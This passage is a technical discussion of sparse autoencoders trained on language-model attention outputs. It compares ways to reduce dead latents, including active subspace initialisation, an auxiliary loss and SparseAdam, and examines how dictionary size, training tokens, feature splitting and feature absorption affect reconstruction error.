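A likely reason is that latents start with random directions, which lie partly where attention outputs hardly vary. A TopK SAE trains only the latents with the largest activations on each token. Latents that activate early in training turn towards the directions with more variation and activate more strongly, while the others receive no training signal and do not change.

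Wang and colleagues say they have shown a correlation but haven't resolved its cause. Rank probably isn't the whole explanation. In their results, the residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have nearly the same effective rank, 3,611 and 3,634. Yet with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 32, 61% of the latents were dead at layer 15 and only 1.4% at layer 23.

### Starting in the directions that matter

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, active subspace initialisation, that changes only how training starts. It takes the strongest singular directions of the activations, 768 out of 4,096 in most experiments, and projects every random starting direction onto the space they span. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. Training can still move latents out of this space.

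As a control, projecting the starting directions onto a random subspace instead made the SAEs worse on every measure. So the improvement comes from choosing the right directions, not just from restricting the latents to fewer dimensions. This is good causal evidence that starting directions matter, though it doesn't show that low rank alone causes dead latents.

They compared the method with standard TopK training and with an auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. At layer 15, with 32,768 latents, the results were:

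| L0 | Dead latents, standard | Error, standard | Error, auxiliary loss | Error, active subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20,395 | 0.363 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 50 | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| 60 | 12,239 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.300 |
| 70 | 8,855 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.286 |

Both remedies left almost no dead latents. At an L0 of 50, nearly half of the standard dictionary's latents were dead, yet making almost all of them usable reduced the error by only 5%. In a blind rating of 100 latents, the new ones were about as interpretable as the old ones.

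The number of dead latents is a poor guide to how much an SAE misses. At layer 7, the auxiliary loss left 98 dead latents and active subspace initialisation left about 5,300, but active subspace initialisation had the lower error, 0.289 against 0.298.

Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,000 to 1 million latents on the same layer. Active subspace initialisation gave lower error than standard training and the auxiliary loss at every size, although at the largest sizes it left more dead latents than the auxiliary loss did. For a given number of live latents, dictionaries trained with the auxiliary loss had the highest error, so the latents it had revived contributed little.

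The best results at large sizes came from combining the initialisation with a different optimiser, SparseAdam. The usual choice, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight. Wang and colleagues argue that these averages become outdated while a latent is inactive and cause an oversized update when it next activates, which can switch it off permanently. SparseAdam updates a latent's weights and averages only when the latent is active. With both changes, the share of dead latents in dictionaries of 1 million latents fell from 87% to below 1%.

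These runs don't show where the error at attention outputs would level off, because Wang and colleagues didn't fit a constant term to them. They also used 800 million tokens at every dictionary size. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-4's residual stream, the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size. By that rule, a dictionary 64 times as large needs about 15 times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues describe their losses as converged, but if the largest SAEs needed longer training, the runs understate how much increasing the dictionary size reduces the error.

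The benefit also depends on the training schedule. The initialisation helped little when training began with many active latents and gradually reduced their number, because the latents drifted away from the active subspace in the meantime. Llama Scope used this kind of schedule.

### What is lost in the neglected directions

Starting every latent in the strongest directions might cause the SAE to miss the weak ones. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing live latents with what they call the dead subspace, where attention outputs barely vary. SAEs missed this subspace whether or not their latents started in the strongest directions. In both cases, no live latent had a cosine similarity above 0.15 with the dead subspace, and nearly all were below 0.05.

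The new initialisation reduced the error within the dead subspace only slightly, from 0.00350 with standard training to 0.00334. If these figures are on the same scale as the total errors, the dead subspace accounts for only about 1% of the total error.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Signals in the subspace may be too weak for an SAE to learn, or the subspace may contain only small components of features that lie mostly outside it. In the second case, the SAE captures the features but slightly distorts their directions.

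These weak signals probably don't matter much on average, since about 60% of the dimensions accounted for just 1% of the loss in the test of predictions. They could still matter on a few tokens. Deleting the dead subspace from the original model and recording the change in loss for each token would show whether they do.

### When a larger dictionary does worse

Larger dictionaries do not always work better. He and colleagues trained attention SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B and compared them at the same target L0, either 80 or 160. The larger dictionaries recovered the model's performance less stably, and at layer 2 they explained an unusually low share of the variance at both sparsity levels.

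He et al. suggest that the larger dictionaries may suffer from feature splitting and feature absorption. In splitting, several narrow latents replace a broader one. For example, a single latent for copying "board" might become one for "chalkboard" and another for "keyboard".

In absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some of the general latent's inputs. Suppose a head's output for the surname "Okonkwo" is $g + s$, where $g$ is a direction for surnames in general and $s$ identifies this one. Separate latents for $g$ and $s$ reconstruct the output perfectly at a penalty of $2\lambda$, but a single latent with the direction $g+s$ does so at a penalty of $\lambda$. The general surname latent then stays off for "Okonkwo", so its activations no longer mark every surname.

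Both processes make latents harder to interpret, but neither has to increase the reconstruction error. Absorption even frees an active latent to represent something else. A dictionary of 65,000 latents can contain the 16,000 latents of the smaller one and leave the rest unused, so the best possible larger dictionary does at least as well on the training loss. If the larger dictionary explains less variance at the same L0, as it does at layer 2, training failed to find a good solution. He and colleagues also mention optimisation difficulty at that layer, which fits the result better than either process does.

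The larger dictionary may have had too little training. Both sizes used 5 billion tokens, but the rule from Gao and colleagues suggests that a dictionary four times as large needs about 2.5 times as many. Gao and colleagues also found that the largest learning rate that converges shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size, so the larger dictionary might have needed half the learning rate, but the Qwen3 SAEs all used the same one. Dead latents could have contributed too, but He and colleagues don't report how many there were.

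This argument applies less directly to the model's performance, because SAE training doesn't optimize for it. A larger dictionary could reduce the squared error but move the remaining error into directions that matter more to later layers. Splitting might cause this, although nobody has tested that on these SAEs.

Larger dictionaries did better in other collections. At every site in Llama Scope, including attention outputs, SAEs with 128,000 latents explained more variance and damaged the model's predictions less than SAEs with 32,000 at the same L0. Some of the additional latents were new rather than combinations of old ones. In the residual stream, for example, a larger SAE had a latent specific to Brexit, while the closest latent in the smaller SAEs covered historical movements in general.

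For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on $z$ with 16,000 latents at every layer, and larger ones with 65,000 latents for the 2B model and 131,000 for the 9B model. They report that larger SAEs reconstruct better at a given sparsity, all else being equal, but the larger attention SAEs also trained on more tokens (8 billion rather than 4 billion). Their fuller comparison of sizes, with up to 524,000 latents, used the same number of tokens for all but the smallest SAE, but it covers only the residual stream.

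### More latents, more active latents or better training

At layer 15 and an L0 of 40, Wang and colleagues lowered the error from 0.363 to 0.337 with active subspace initialisation. Standard training reached about the same error with nine more active latents. At an L0 of 70, the initialisation reduced the error by only 2.5%, so better training matters most when few latents can be active.

Raising L0 from 40 to 70 with the improved training lowered the error by another 15%. More active latents can recover content that is spread over many tokens, and they leave room for dense signals, which would otherwise use up much of a small L0. But they also make each description longer.

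More latents mainly help with rare content, and only if the method can use them. In QK diagonalisation, the extra pairs were mostly dead or cancelled out. For SAEs, the frequency threshold found by Templeton and colleagues depends on the number of live latents in the dictionary, not on its nominal size. In the largest runs of Wang and colleagues, 87% of latents were dead and about 136,000 were live, while the improved training left more than a million live. If the threshold also holds for attention outputs, the improved training would lower the frequency at which a feature has an even chance of getting its own latent from about one in 136,000 tokens to one in a million.

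Average error would barely change with this improvement, because such features are rare. A more direct test would be to repeat Kissane and colleagues' count of induction latents on both dictionaries. If the improved dictionary had latents for many more copied tokens, it would have closed part of the gap for rare tokens, even with almost the same FVU. If the count hardly changed, the additional latents would probably be splitting common features more finely.
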